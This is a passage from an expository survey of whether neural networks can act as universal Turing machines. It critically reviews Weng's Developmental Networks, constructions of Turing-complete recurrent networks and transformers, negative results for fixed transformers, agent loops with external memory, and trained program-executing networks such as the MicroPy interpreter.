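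If the network runs out of neurons, Theorem 2 guarantees only that its response is optimal in the sense of maximum likelihood, a standard statistical criterion that favours the explanation that makes the observations most probable. The proof for DN-2, in Weng, Zheng and Wu's *Developmental Network Two, Its Optimality, and Emergent Turing Machines* (2022), assigns to each neuron the region of patterns that are closer to it than to its competitors, and assumes that the neuron has zero probability of producing a pattern outside that region. Given this assumption, the closest neuron is also the most likely. The guarantee therefore concerns how the network represents its experience, and the next action may still be wrong, as when the five-neuron network chose the closest neuron and reported that F was true.

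According to Theorem 3, a DN can program itself for general purposes after it has learned a universal machine and the programs for those purposes. In the sketch, a grand table contains the universal machine's table and the table for each task. A DN looks up an entry in the same way whatever the entry means, so it can learn this table like any other. Weng equates auto-programming with learning and executing the grand table.

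Weng's example combines the AND automaton with one that tracks whether it has read an odd or even number of symbols. The combined table has eight states and five inputs, two of which make the network switch tasks. The network can switch between the tasks, but its teacher supplied the rules for both. Weng recommends teaching the network the tasks before teaching it the universal machine because, as he puts it, the universal machine calls them. Turing's universal machine doesn't need to be taught the tasks first, since it reads each new program from the tape.

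Theorem 4 is an extension of the Church-Turing thesis. It says that the following three statements about a machine are equivalent:

- With suitable sensors, effectors and a DN, the machine can program itself for general purposes in the real world.
- The machine can compute every function that a person can compute with pencil and paper.
- The machine can compute every function that a Turing machine can compute.

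*An Algorithmic Theory for Conscious Learning* (Weng, 2022) goes further and claims that Weng's 2020 work proved the Church-Turing thesis itself. The 2018 sketch falls well short of a proof. It gets from the first statement to the second by treating pencil-and-paper work as a special case of acting in the real world. But a DN is an ordinary computer program connected to sensors and effectors, so assuming that it can carry out every pencil-and-paper method amounts to assuming the disputed half of the thesis.

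### What the experiments tested

In DN-2, hidden neurons can connect to one another, and several can fire at once. Weng and colleagues developed it partly because the original DN matches whole patterns, so a teacher must demonstrate an exhaustive set of them. They tested DN-2 on navigation, planning and recognizing speech sounds.

For navigation, they trained a network on a mobile phone to follow campus paths, using camera images and directions from Google's mapping service. They then froze its weights and tested it on new routes. Over 1,155 steps, the network's choice differed from the user's intention 62 times, or 5.4%. It also made nine errors (0.8%) that it could not recover from, such as bumping into an obstacle. Most errors involved obstacles that had not appeared in training.

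To test planning, they taught 15 simulated agents seven basic skills in a maze, such as turning a corner or avoiding an obstacle. The agents then learned two routes and the cost of each, and had to choose one route. All 15 succeeded with no noise or 5% noise in their sensors, but only ten did with 10% noise and none with 20%. The teacher had also demonstrated the comparison for every pair of costs from 1 to 13, so the agents had 169 examples to look up. The experiment therefore does not show that they learned a general method for comparing numbers.

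In the speech experiment, the networks had to recognise 44 speech sounds and silence. Three of the tests replaced half of the training recordings with new ones. On these, the average error rate was 7.2% for the original DN and 1.8% for DN-2, although DN-2 had slightly fewer hidden neurons.

Weng also describes a language experiment in which a DN learned 1,862 English and French sentences. It represented the meaning of each partial sentence as a state, and a sentence and its translation could share states. A complete transition table would have about 46.6 million cells, but the sentences used only 10,202 of them, or 0.02%. This is good evidence that creating neurons on demand saves much space when most of a table is never used.

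None of these experiments ran a universal program, which would have required the network to read the description of an unfamiliar machine and carry it out without further training. Weng and colleagues nevertheless call DN-2 a universal Turing machine because it can learn a separate Turing machine for each part of a route. That standard would also include anything that can store any machine's table, such as a notebook. A universal machine in Turing's sense runs new programs without changing its own table, whereas DN-2 changes its weights and may add neurons to learn a new task.

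Elsewhere, Weng describes the experiments more modestly, writing that fully automatic programming occurs in them "as short transitions of TM". A test with the 15-state machine should be easy and would probably succeed. It would confirm that a DN can store a universal table, which is hardly in doubt, but it would not be evidence that the network can invent programs.

All these proofs and experiments come from Weng and his collaborators, and none of the papers includes an independent replication. In *Brains as Naturally Emerging Turing Machines*, Weng thanks Hao Ye of Fudan University for checking the proofs and finding two gaps, which Weng says he has since filled.

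### What the teacher contributes

A DN's teacher shows it every state and every move, so the network, unlike Biermann's program, does not have to guess the states. If the patterns are noise-free, a short conventional program that wrote each observed rule into a table would learn just as quickly and make no more errors.

The teacher already has the universal machine's table and teaches it to the DN one entry at a time, as Turing did with his P-type machine, but the DN needs only one demonstration per entry.

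It is still fair to say that the DN learns the table. Demonstrations from a different machine would have given it a different table, so the universal one was not built in. A network can therefore acquire a universal machine through experience, but this does not establish whether it could do so without a teacher who already had the machine.

Acquiring a universal machine also doesn't give the network any programs to run on it, including one that writes other programs. Current language models can write programs, as a later section describes, but they learn in a very different way. Weng and colleagues reply that a DN acquires its programs over a lifetime, starting with simple skills that help it learn more complex ones. They compare it to an adult who reads the rules in a textbook and can apply them immediately. Such an adult behaves much like a universal machine, but the DN experiments don't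 include a network that learns a new procedure by reading it.

### Noise and attention

Weng argues that a DN does more than a lookup table because it can handle patterns that don't exactly match any it was trained on. In the language experiment, Weng added random noise to the words, which would have made an exact lookup table fail on almost every one. The network made no errors when the signal made up 90% of the input's power, and still recognised about 98% of states when the signal made up 60%.

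This is an advantage, but a universal machine needs much higher reliability than most tasks in the physical world. A robot that turns slightly too far can correct itself when it sees the next image. A network that got 2% of its moves wrong at random would complete a 100-move computation correctly only about 13% of the time. A designer could avoid much of this problem by choosing patterns that are easy to tell apart, but that would bring back some of the hand-made encoding Weng wants to eliminate.

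Weng uses attention to handle cluttered scenes. An image with 640 by 480 pixels and ten possible values per pixel can take 10^307,200 forms, so no network could store a rule for each. Instead, a hidden neuron can connect to only part of the image and the state. It tracks how much each input varies when the neuron fires, and cuts connections to inputs that vary unusually widely. In the navigation experiment, Weng and colleagues found that some neurons kept their connections to detectors for road edges and lost those to detectors for shadows, whose shapes kept changing. These neurons had learned which part of the scene mattered without the teacher marking it.

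### Learning without imposed actions

The demonstrations so far depend on a teacher who sets the network's actions directly. Weng proposes that a DN could learn by imitation instead. A young network would first produce innate actions and observe their effects. It would link each action to its effect because the two occur together, and a similar effect produced by someone else could later trigger the action. Weng gives the example of a baby who hears its own crying and later cries when it hears another baby cry.

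He also calculates how much teaching this could save. Suppose a task has ten stages, each of which can vary in ten ways. A learner that treats each of the 10^10 possible sequences separately would need an example of every one. A teacher who sets the actions at each stage would need to give only 100 demonstrations. With imitation, the teacher would give ten, one for each stage, and the learner would practise the other 90 variations alone.

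Weng's calculation of the saving explicitly assumes that the learner can already imitate "using correct states in contexts". For a universal machine, finding the correct states is a large part of the problem. A DN that learned only by watching would not see the teacher's states, so it would have to infer the rules from moves alone. Its matching rule gives it no way to determine which moves share a state.

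The 2022 paper presents no new experiments on imitation. Weng writes that such experiments would require chips that can run and train a brain-sized network in real time. He thinks machines could in theory rediscover Newton's physics without human teachers, but that this would take so much time and so many resources that people will set up schools for robots instead.

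## Can a neural network's weights hold a universal machine?

A network can hold a universal machine if a person or a compiler chooses the weights. A few dozen units can store the machine's transition table, but the tape is harder to represent because it has no limit and a network has a fixed number of weights. Researchers have put the tape in the digits of a number, in the text the network writes, and in an external memory. These results show that suitable weights exist, but they don't imply that training would find them.

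To store a table, we give the network one input for each state and one for each symbol. We set the inputs for the current state and symbol to 1 and the rest to 0. A hidden unit that computes max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) from a state input *x* and a symbol input *y* outputs 1 only when both are 1. As in a DN, the 15-state universal machine needs 30 such units. The weights leaving each unit turn on the outputs for the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

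### A tape inside a number

In the early 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network of fixed size can simulate any Turing machine. A recurrent network feeds its own values back into itself at every step. Their network splits the tape into two stacks, which are piles of symbols that can change only at the top. One stack holds everything to the left of the head, and the other holds the scanned square and everything to its right. To move the head right, the network removes the top symbol from the right-hand stack and puts the symbol that replaces it on the left-hand stack.

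Each stack is a single rational number. The network writes the symbol 0 as the digit 1 and the symbol 1 as the digit 3, then treats the digits as a fraction in base 4, with the top of the stack first. The formula for reading the top symbol appears in Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, and those for adding and removing symbols in Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*:

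push(v, a) = (v + 2a + 1) / 4

top(v) = σ(4v − 2)

pop(v) = 4v − 2 top(v) − 1

The function σ turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1, and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Operation | Value | In base 4 | Stack, top first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start | 0 | 0 | empty |
| push 1 | 3/4 | 0.3 | 1 |
| push 0 | 7/16 | 0.13 | 0, 1 |
| push 1 | 55/64 | 0.313 | 1, 0, 1 |
| pop | 7/16 | 0.13 | 0, 1 |

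For the pop, 4 × 55/64 − 2 equals 23/16, which σ reduces to 1, so the top symbol is 1. Then 4 × 55/64 − 2 − 1 equals 7/16, the value before the last push.

Using the digits 1 and 3 leaves a gap between stacks with 0 on top, whose values are below 1/2, and stacks with 1 on top, whose values are at least 3/4, so σ can separate them without a sudden jump. Ordinary binary has no such gap, because 0.0111…1 can be as close to 0.1 as we like. The network also builds the number itself from input bits that arrive one at a time, so none of the computation happens in the encoding.

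A stack of *k* symbols takes 2*k* bits in this code. Any code needs at least *k* bits, because each of the 2^*k* possible stacks needs its own value. The precision therefore has to grow with the tape. With a fixed number of bits per unit, the network is only a finite automaton. A standard 32-bit number has 24 significant bits, enough for 12 symbols. Bates also built a version that uses base 40, where each pop multiplies the rounding error by 40. With 64-bit numbers, it can pop reliably about nine times, enough to check a string of eight brackets.

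### A tape inside the text

A transformer can read its earlier output, so it doesn't have to pack the tape into one number. It reads that output through attention, which scores each earlier token for relevance and takes a weighted average of the information the tokens carry. Softmax, the usual way of turning scores into weights, gives every token some weight. Hard attention gives all the weight to the token with the highest score, or splits it equally among tied tokens. A position encoding adds numbers to each token to indicate its place in the sequence.

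In Pérez and colleagues' construction, each output records the machine's state and the symbol under the head, but the transformer never writes out the tape. It adds up the past moves to find the head's position, then looks for the last time the head was there and copies the symbol the machine wrote. On the input BAA, for example, the sorting machine's first five moves go right, left, left, right and right, so the head is one square to the right of where it started. It was last there for move 2, when it wrote a B, so it now reads a B. If the head has never visited a square, the transformer reads the original input there, or a blank.

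The construction has one encoder layer, which reads the input, and three decoder layers, which produce the steps. For the 15-state machine, each step is a list of about 50 numbers. Pérez and colleagues assume hard attention, a position encoding and rational numbers of unlimited precision. Attention computes averages, so after *t* steps it produces fractions such as 1/*t*, and the number of bits needed grows like log *t*. This growth is far slower than in the recurrent network because the symbols are in the text and the numbers only identify places in it. A million steps need numbers with some multiple of 20 bits, while the recurrent network needs two million bits for a stack of a million symbols.

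William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal adapted this method in 2024 to decoder-only transformers, the type behind most language models. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brosamle and Eckstein, 2026), Merrill and Sabharwal had to change the standard design, for instance by having each token attend only to earlier tokens and not to itself. The transformer's precision grows like log *t*, and its context window must hold the input and every step. With a polynomial number of steps, such a transformer can solve every problem a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time.

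Most of these proofs replace softmax with hard attention. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves completeness with softmax itself. The basic model is Turing-complete when the input repeats a single symbol, but for arbitrary inputs it needs a relative position encoding, which represents the distance between tokens.

### Reusing the same space

A transcript of every step gets very long, even if the machine uses little tape. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou et al., 2023) describes a transformer that avoids this by taking its whole output as its next input. The input has *n* columns, which hold a program, a memory, a scratchpad and a counter for the current instruction. On each pass, the transformer fetches one instruction, carries it out and updates the counter. One design has a single kind of instruction, which subtracts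 one number in memory from another and jumps to a chosen instruction if the result is not positive. Like Turing's trained machine with its single NAND instruction, this design is universal except that its memory is limited.

Larger problems need both a larger sheet and sharper attention. In *On the Existence of Universal Simulators of Attention*, Dutta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) point out that the factor that sharpens the attention must be at least log(*n*³/*ε*) for *n* columns and an error of *ε*. With an error of 1%, the minimum is about 25 for a thousand columns and 46 for a million.

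Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, keep both the precision and the number of weights fixed. Their context window holds *s* tokens, where *s* is the amount of tape the machine needs, and each token names a symbol and a state. The transformer has one layer and works as follows:

1. The position encoding gives the oldest token in the window the number 2, the newest the number 1 and all the others 0.
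2. Hard attention picks the token with the 2 and copies its symbol.
3. The network combines this symbol with the state in the newest token and looks up the rule.
4. It writes a new token, and the oldest one drops out of the window.

The window is therefore a circular tape, like the string of the bi-tag system. Moving the simulated head left requires sending the symbols almost all the way around, so *t* steps can take on the order of *t* × *s* tokens. Li and Wang prove that a window of this length gives exactly the power of a Turing machine with on the order of *s* squares. If the weights contain a universal table, the program can go in the prompt. For a longer tape, the weights stay the same, but the 2 in the position encoding has to be further back.

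| Construction | Precision | Position information | Context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siegelmann and Sontag | grows in proportion to the tape | none | none |
| Pérez and colleagues | unlimited, though order log *t* is enough | position of each token | input and every step |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | order log *t* | each token sees only earlier ones | input and every step |
| Giannou and colleagues | order log *n* | a code for each column | *n* columns, reused on each pass |
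| Li and Wang | fixed | relative code that changes with the window | in proportion to the tape |
| Jiang and colleagues | unlimited | relative code | input and every step |

Something grows in every row of the table, and Cui, Wei and He (2026) conclude in *Position* that such results describe a family of transformers, one for each input length, and do not show that any single transformer system is Turing-complete. They compare the family to circuits, each of which handles inputs of only one length.

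This is right about a deployed model, whose window and precision are fixed. But the comparison with circuits goes too far, because the circuit for length 101 may be unrelated to the one for length 100. Li and Wang's transformer keeps all its weights and follows one formula for every window length. It is more like a computer given more memory, so it counts as universal by the standard we applied to physical computers.

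### Compiling a table into weights

Bates's library turns these proofs into working software. The user supplies a transition table and a list of halting states, and the program writes out all the weights of a network that simulates the machine, without any training. Besides the recurrent network, the library can build a transformer based on a 2021 design by Colin Wei, Yining Chen and Tengyu Ma, which stores positions as binary numbers and so avoids fractions such as 1/*t*.

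At each step, the transformer looks up the rule with detector units like those described above. A chain of binary adders then adds 1 to the head's position or subtracts 1 from it. Several attention layers find the last step at which the head was on the new square, with each layer working out one binary digit of the step number. Another layer copies the symbol written at that step.

Bates's main example checks whether brackets balance. The Turing machine has six states and five symbols. With a limit of 100 steps, the network represents each step by 59 numbers and has ten attention layers. It uses softmax but multiplies the scores by 9,999, which produces effectively hard attention. The values it works with are all 0 or 1, so 32-bit arithmetic is exact.

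If given the 15-state table, the same program should produce a universal machine that works up to a chosen number of steps. The user must set that limit in advance because it determines how many binary digits the network has for representing positions. Doubling the limit requires only one more digit.

### Programming a network whose weights never change

In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) construct one transformer of constant size that computes different functions when only the prompt changes. Their proof assumes hard attention and an unlimited context window. They note that the existence of such a transformer doesn't imply that a real one learns to work this way.

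In *Fixed Universal Transformers*, Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) put the program in the embedding, the matrix that turns each token into a list of numbers. The embedding holds the weights of a target transformer in separate blocks, and the fixed network picks out the right block at each layer. The fixed network can use only 0s and 1s as weights. Random weights also work, with probability 1, if the lists are long enough.

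The lists can get very long. To imitate a transformer with four layers, one attention head per layer and vectors of 64 numbers, the construction needs 640 numbers per token. With eight heads per layer, it needs 861,184. Liu and colleagues prove that the lists must grow exponentially with depth in any method that reproduces the target's attention patterns.

Their network is universal only for transformers of a given size that consist of attention alone. It always stops after a fixed number of layers, so by Nozaki's halting test it is not universal in Turing's sense. Dutta and colleagues prove a similarly limited result. Their network takes the description of a single attention layer and the layer's input, and reproduces the layer's output.

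### What one fixed transformer cannot do

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) proves several negative results about whether a single transformer can match a Turing machine's final answer on every input for which the machine halts. The transformer may write a chain of thought of any length, and its steps need not resemble the machine's. It uses softmax and rotary position encoding, a common method that represents the distance between two tokens by angles of rotation.

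With finite precision, such a transformer cannot even do arithmetic on inputs of every length. In the sums 1+1, 1+1+1 and so on, each extra "+1" changes the answer. But rounding leaves only finitely many angles, so the position encoding repeats after some number of tokens. Softmax also divides by a total that grows with the number of tokens. If numbers have *q* decimal places and cannot exceed 10^*q*, more than 10^(2*q*) equivalent tokens make this total overflow, and the attention weights become zero. Beyond some length, adding a full period of "+1"s therefore leaves the network's later calculations unchanged, and the network gives two different sums the same answer.

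The proof depends on this particular treatment of overflow, and with six decimal places it needs more than a trillion repetitions. The transformer can no longer distinguish one place in its text from another, although it does not run out of memory, because the text can be any length.

With unlimited precision there is no rounding, but attention spreads too thin. Qiao and colleagues prove that if we change one token other than the last in an input of *n* tokens, the final scores of a transformer with *L* layers change by at most

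C × (ln *n*)^(*L* − 1) / *n*

where C depends only on the transformer. Softmax scores have a limited range here, so no token can get more than some fixed multiple of 1/*n* of the weight. In later layers, the change also arrives through all the tokens in between. At position *j* its size is about 1/*j*, and averaging these contributions adds a factor of ln *n* per layer.

For three layers, the expression after C falls from about 0.048 at a thousand tokens to 0.00019 at a million. With 32 layers, it rises until about 29 trillion tokens and drops below 1 only at around 10^68. The bound matters for computability in principle, but it puts no useful limit on a deep model at realistic lengths.

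Some machines change their answers when only a few symbols change. For example, replacing one "+" with "×" can change the value of an arithmetic expression of any length. Qiao and colleagues prove that no fixed transformer can match such a machine if the transformer's highest-scoring token must always lead the others by some fixed margin.

A transformer that picks the highest score needs no margin, so the paper gives a separate argument for that case. Suppose two long expressions differ in one symbol and have the answers 1 and 0. At some point the network must write different tokens for them, although its scores are almost identical for the two expressions. The output layer adds a constant, called a bias, to each token's score, and the difference between the two tokens' biases must lie in a very narrow interval. This interval shrinks as the expressions get longer, so at most one exact value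 works for all of them, and random training hits that value with probability zero.

This theorem assumes that the target machine is sensitive and that training spreads the final weights continuously over the possible values. It also assumes a limit on how many different chains of thought count as acceptable for an input of length *n*. For machines that a single symbol can affect, that number must grow more slowly than about √*n*. Real weights have finitely many possible values, so a correct setting, if one existed, could have a positive probability. Qiao and colleagues say that the theorem does not apply to finite precision. A trained network could also fail to be Turing-complete and still be right on every input it ever receives.

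### Why both sets of theorems hold

The positive and negative results describe different transformers. Both have fixed precision, but Li and Wang's uses hard attention and a position encoding that always marks the oldest token in the window, however far back it is. Qiao and colleagues' transformer uses softmax attention and a fixed encoding, without such a marker. With a fixed encoding, Li and Wang's transformer would have a fixed window and could handle only a limited amount of tape.

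Pérez and colleagues avoid the thinning of attention because hard attention can give one token full weight at any distance. Jiang and colleagues use softmax, but they allow unlimited precision and require no margin, so even a tiny difference in scores can determine the next token. A probability of zero doesn't rule out weights that someone constructs on purpose. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether a transformer of their type with unlimited precision could be Turing-complete without further conditions.

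### Adding a memory and a loop

Qiao and colleagues then prove that finite-precision transformers are enough if a program calls them repeatedly and keeps the tape in an external memory, a system they call an agent. The state is written on the tape next to the scanned symbol, as in Turing's encoding. One transformer checks whether the machine has halted. If it has not, a search tool cuts out the state and its two neighbouring symbols, a second transformer applies the rule, and a replacement tool puts the result back.

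If the sorting machine's memory contains `B1AA`, the tool cuts out `B1A`. The second transformer returns `2BB`, and the memory becomes `2BBA`. This is the machine's second move. The agent needs at most one cycle per move, plus one to stop. The second transformer always receives a short input, so neither rounding nor thin attention is a problem. The first transformer reads the entire memory, but it only has to detect a halting marker. With a suitable prompt, a single transformer can do both jobs.

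The tools run in linear time and are the same for every machine, so the computation isn't hidden in them. The transformer contributes only a finite table, which the 30 detector units could also store. Universality comes from combining that table with a loop and a memory that can grow.

Qiao and colleagues tested the idea on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators, using three language models. Each model attempted the expressions both in one response and as an agent that chose an operator, calculated its result and wrote it back to memory. At 30 operators, the agents' accuracy was higher by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air.

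Across all expression lengths, GLM4.5-air scored 72.9% alone and 83.4% as an agent. Its mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but failures such as invalid formatting or cut-off output rose from 11 to 90. On short expressions, the agents sometimes did no better than the models alone, or did worse, because every extra call is another chance to make a mistake.

The agents could also write much more, because each of their many calls could use 512 tokens, while a single response was limited to 1,024 in total. Cut-off answers can explain few of GLM4.5-air's failures when it worked alone, but the limit may still have affected how it worked. The expressions were far too short to test the theorems, so the experiment is evidence that small steps and an external memory make these models more reliable, but not that they let the models compute more functions.

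## Can gradient descent find such weights?

In all these constructions, people or compilers chose the weights. Since 2014, researchers have used gradient descent to train networks to run programs. The early networks did well on short inputs and failed on longer ones. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026), Xu, Yang and colleagues trained a transformer to execute programs in a Turing-complete language. It made no mistakes on 252 test programs, one of which took 59 times as many steps as any program in training. However, a hand-written interpreter had generated every step the transformer learned from.

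### Early networks that ran programs

In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained an LSTM to read a short Python program one character at a time and then write the number the program prints. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with extra cells that help it retain information over many steps. The programs could contain arithmetic, variables, if-statements and loops, but not nested loops, because the network read each program only once and had limited memory.

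The network learned to add two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy, but it received the correct earlier digits before predicting each new one. Its accuracy without them would almost certainly be lower. Its mistakes on programs suggest that it was approximating. It answered 5229 instead of 5259 for 5997 − 738, and 49626 instead of 49136 for 16 × 3071, getting the first and last digits right both times. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer and the expressions more deeply nested. The test programs came from the same distribution as the training programs, and Zaremba and Sutskever wrote that they did not know how much the network relied on memorisation.

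*Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) gave a neural network an external memory, with heads that read and write. A Turing machine's head is on exactly one square, but these heads spread over all the memory locations, usually concentrating on one. A small change in the network's weights therefore shifts a head slightly, so gradient descent can train the network to use the memory. The networks learned from inputs and outputs alone.

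One network learned to copy sequences of up to 20 random items and could then copy 50 with very few mistakes, while an ordinary LSTM got rapidly worse beyond 20. It seemed to have found the method a programmer would use, writing each item in the next location, then returning to the start and reading the items back in order. On a sequence of 120 it wrote one item twice, which pushed the later ones back by one place. Its memory had 128 locations, so sequences longer than that overwrote their own beginnings. Another network learned to repeat a copy up to ten times. When asked for more repetitions, it kept copying but failed to track the number of copies, and it signalled the end after every copy beyond the eleventh. Despite the name, none of these networks was a universal machine, since each had learned a single task.

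In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, Reed and de Freitas (2015) trained an LSTM on traces that recorded every step of a main program and the smaller programs it called. One of the programs was bubble sort, which repeatedly sweeps through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. After training on 1,216 traces from lists of up to 20 numbers, the network could sort lists of up to about 60. On longer lists, its sweeps took the wrong number of steps. An LSTM without subprograms failed on lists of more than 25 numbers.

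This network stored each program as a list of numbers in a separate memory. Reed and de Freitas could therefore freeze its main weights and teach it a new program, which finds the largest number in a list, without disturbing the old ones. But training had to find the numbers for the new program, so a user could not write a program directly.

In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) suspected that such networks fail because they come to depend on irrelevant features of their training examples, such as length. They rewrote the traces so that each program calls itself on the rest of the problem. Their addition program adds one column of digits, moves left and calls itself again. Every call resets the network's internal state, so the network cannot tell how many columns it has added.

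This leaves only finitely many situations to check, much as thirty checks are enough for the 15-state universal machine. Cai and colleagues could check them all and so prove that a trained network would give the right answer for inputs of any length. But they had to write the recursive traces themselves, and each program still needed its own training.

### A language made of small steps

Xu and colleagues applied the same idea to a whole programming language, MicroPy, which they designed for the purpose. It resembles a very small Python, but it has no built-in numbers, only objects whose attributes have other objects as their values. A binary number is a chain of objects, each with one attribute for its bit and another for the next object in the chain.

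Programs consist of procedures, which can call each other or themselves, and seven basic operations. One operation tests whether two objects are the same, another tests whether an object has a given attribute, a third looks up an attribute's value, and a fourth changes that value. The other three control what happens next: "If" chooses between two expressions, "Seq" evaluates one expression and then another, and "Try" evaluates an expression and, if it fails, undoes its effects and moves to an alternative. To flip a string of bits, for example, a procedure writes the opposite of the first bit, checks whether there is a next one, and if so calls itself on the rest.

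None of the seven operations creates a new object, so all the objects must exist at the start. They can form a chain that the program uses as its memory. With a long enough chain, MicroPy can express any computation.

The transformer's input contains the definitions of the procedures, the current values of variables and attributes, and a stack of unfinished expressions. The transformer uses this input to write the next step, which is always a retrieval or a rewrite. A retrieval looks something up in the input, such as a procedure's definition or a variable's latest value. A rewrite simplifies an expression, for instance by replacing "If true then A, else B" with A. There are finitely many kinds of step, so a model that has learned all of them can execute any program that fits in its context window. Like a universal Turing machine, it has fixed rules and reads the program as data.

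### Erasing finished work

If the transformer kept every step in its context window, the text would soon get too long. Xu and colleagues avoid this with PENCIL, a method that Chenxiao Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025. A short program outside the transformer looks for text of the form on the left and replaces it with the text on the right:

`α call β → γ return` becomes `α γ`

Here α is the earlier text, β is a piece of working and γ is its result. "Call", "return" and the arrow stand for special markers. The working disappears once its result is known.

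The length of the text then depends on how much the computation has to remember at once, not on how many steps it has taken. The longest multiplication in the tests took 7,552 steps, but no multiplication needed more than 2,197 tokens at a time.

### Executing one step

Xu and colleagues illustrate the method with two procedures, `foo` and `bar`, which both return their input unchanged. To evaluate `foo(bar(obj1))`, the input first gives each part of the program a name:

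- `Exp1` is `bar(obj1)`
- `Exp2` is `foo(Exp1)`
- `Exp3`, the body of `foo`, is "look up x"
- `Exp4`, the body of `bar`, is also "look up x"

At first, the stack contains only `Exp2`. The transformer finds the definition of `Exp2` in its input and writes an arrow, then `foo(Exp1)`, then a return marker. The outer program then replaces `Exp2` with `foo(Exp1)`, and the new text becomes the transformer's next input.

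The table continues from there. The right-hand end of the stack holds the expression the transformer is working on. Some rows combine several smaller steps, and the table leaves out the records of changed attributes, which are empty in this example.

| What happens | Stack afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Retrieve `Exp2` | `foo(Exp1)` |
| Start on the argument of `foo` | `foo(Exp1)`, `Exp1` |
| Retrieve `Exp1` | `foo(Exp1)`, `bar(obj1)` |
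| Retrieve `bar` and set its variable | `foo(Exp1)`, x = `obj1`, `Exp4` |
| Retrieve `Exp4` | `foo(Exp1)`, x = `obj1`, look up x |
| Retrieve x and erase the call to `bar` | `foo(Exp1)`, `obj1` |
| Retrieve `foo` and set its variable | x = `obj1`, `Exp3` |
| Retrieve `Exp3`, then x, and erase the call to `foo` | `obj1` |

Both procedures have a variable named x. A deeper stack may have many variables with that name, and the transformer has to use the most recent one without being told explicitly where in the text to look.

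### Training on random programs

The training examples came from random programs that did nothing useful. An ordinary, hand-written MicroPy interpreter ran each program and recorded the steps. Each example paired the text before a step with the text the transformer should write.

Xu and colleagues generated the programs in two ways. The program sampler draws whole programs from a random grammar and can use every step of each run. This covers a wide range of programs, but some situations hardly ever arise by chance. The plan sampler therefore starts from a chosen situation, such as a variable lookup inside the condition of an "If", inside a "Try", with certain variables already set. It builds a program that reaches this situation, runs it and keeps only the step where that situation occurs. It can also put the program inside a larger random one, so that the relevant facts appear among irrelevant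 ones.

The transformer had 59.5 million weights in ten layers and used a standard design with rotary position encoding. It trained on 250,000 batches of 1,966,080 tokens, or about 490 billion tokens, which took about a week on eight graphics processors. None of the programs in the training data ran for more than 128 steps.

### Results on unfamiliar programs

The test programs applied six hand-written functions to inputs of different sizes. Two of the functions deal with satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can be assigned true and false values that meet a list of conditions. One function checks a given assignment, and the other searches for an assignment that meets the conditions.

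| Function | Programs | Longest run (steps) | Longest input (tokens) | Steps tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy bits | 9 | 422 | 725 | 2,250 |
| Flip bits | 9 | 572 | 774 | 3,060 |
| Add | 9 | 2,365 | 1,514 | 12,753 |
| Multiply | 9 | 7,552 | 2,197 | 24,379 |
| Check SAT | 36 | 628 | 1,398 | 10,015 |
| Solve SAT | 180 | 5,020 | 2,091 | 172,251 |

The transformer predicted every token of all 224,708 steps correctly. Nobody had trained it to add or solve SAT problems, but it carried out these functions by reading their definitions in its input, without any change to its weights. Xu and colleagues contrast their model with Turing Programs, a 2024 method by Kaiying Hou and colleagues that helps transformers handle longer inputs by breaking algorithms into small updates. That method trains a separate model for each task.

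The model generalized to runs with more steps, but each step was short and of a familiar kind. Training allowed inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, and no test input was longer than 2,197. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) similarly addresses overfitting to the program lengths in training data by applying the same small network once for each position in the program.

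### How general is the trained interpreter?

The tests were small. The numbers had at most ten bits, and the SAT problems had at most four variables, so the solver never had more than 16 combinations to try. Xu and colleagues trained the final model only once, so it is unknown how often training from a different random start would work as well.

A perfect score on 224,708 steps also doesn't rule out rare errors. A model that got one step in 75,000 wrong at random would have about a 5% chance of getting all of them right. It would make about 13 mistakes in a program of a million steps.

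Two failures of models whose training data had gaps are more revealing. In the first, the model had to merge two lists of changes into one list of 52 entries, longer than anything it had written in training. It wrote 107 tokens correctly, then put `obj182` where `obj47` belonged, and got the remaining 200 or so tokens right. The output looked normal, so a user would have had no warning of the mistake.

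In the second, the training programs had never included a procedure with no arguments. On a program that used one, the model got seven tokens wrong in 3,544 steps, all of them around the empty brackets, and so failed to execute the program. Xu and colleagues added both kinds of case to the training data for the final model, which handled these examples correctly.

A person who understood the rules for calling a procedure would probably not be confused by an empty list of arguments. The model seems to have learned rules that apply to new programs, but only for the kinds of steps covered in its training. The same researchers designed the language, the training data and the tests, and they knew which kinds of steps were likely to cause trouble, so programs written by outsiders would better test whether other gaps remain.

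The model also depends on the exact format of its training data. When Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the MicroPy source code, it wrote its own version of the interpreter, but only 72.6% of its 996 predicted steps matched exactly.

The trained model is universal only up to a fixed memory size, although the language has no such limit. Each object's name is a single token from a fixed list, which limits the number of objects in a program, just as 64-bit addresses limit the memory that a processor can use. A larger context window alone would not remove this limit. The model would also need names made of several tokens, or some other way of finding objects, and would have to learn to use them.

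### Learning instructions exactly

Tests like these can never cover every program. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) instead proves that gradient descent can, with high probability, train networks to execute instructions without errors. The networks are much simpler than transformers, with two layers of weights, but the proof assumes that their hidden layer is infinitely wide.

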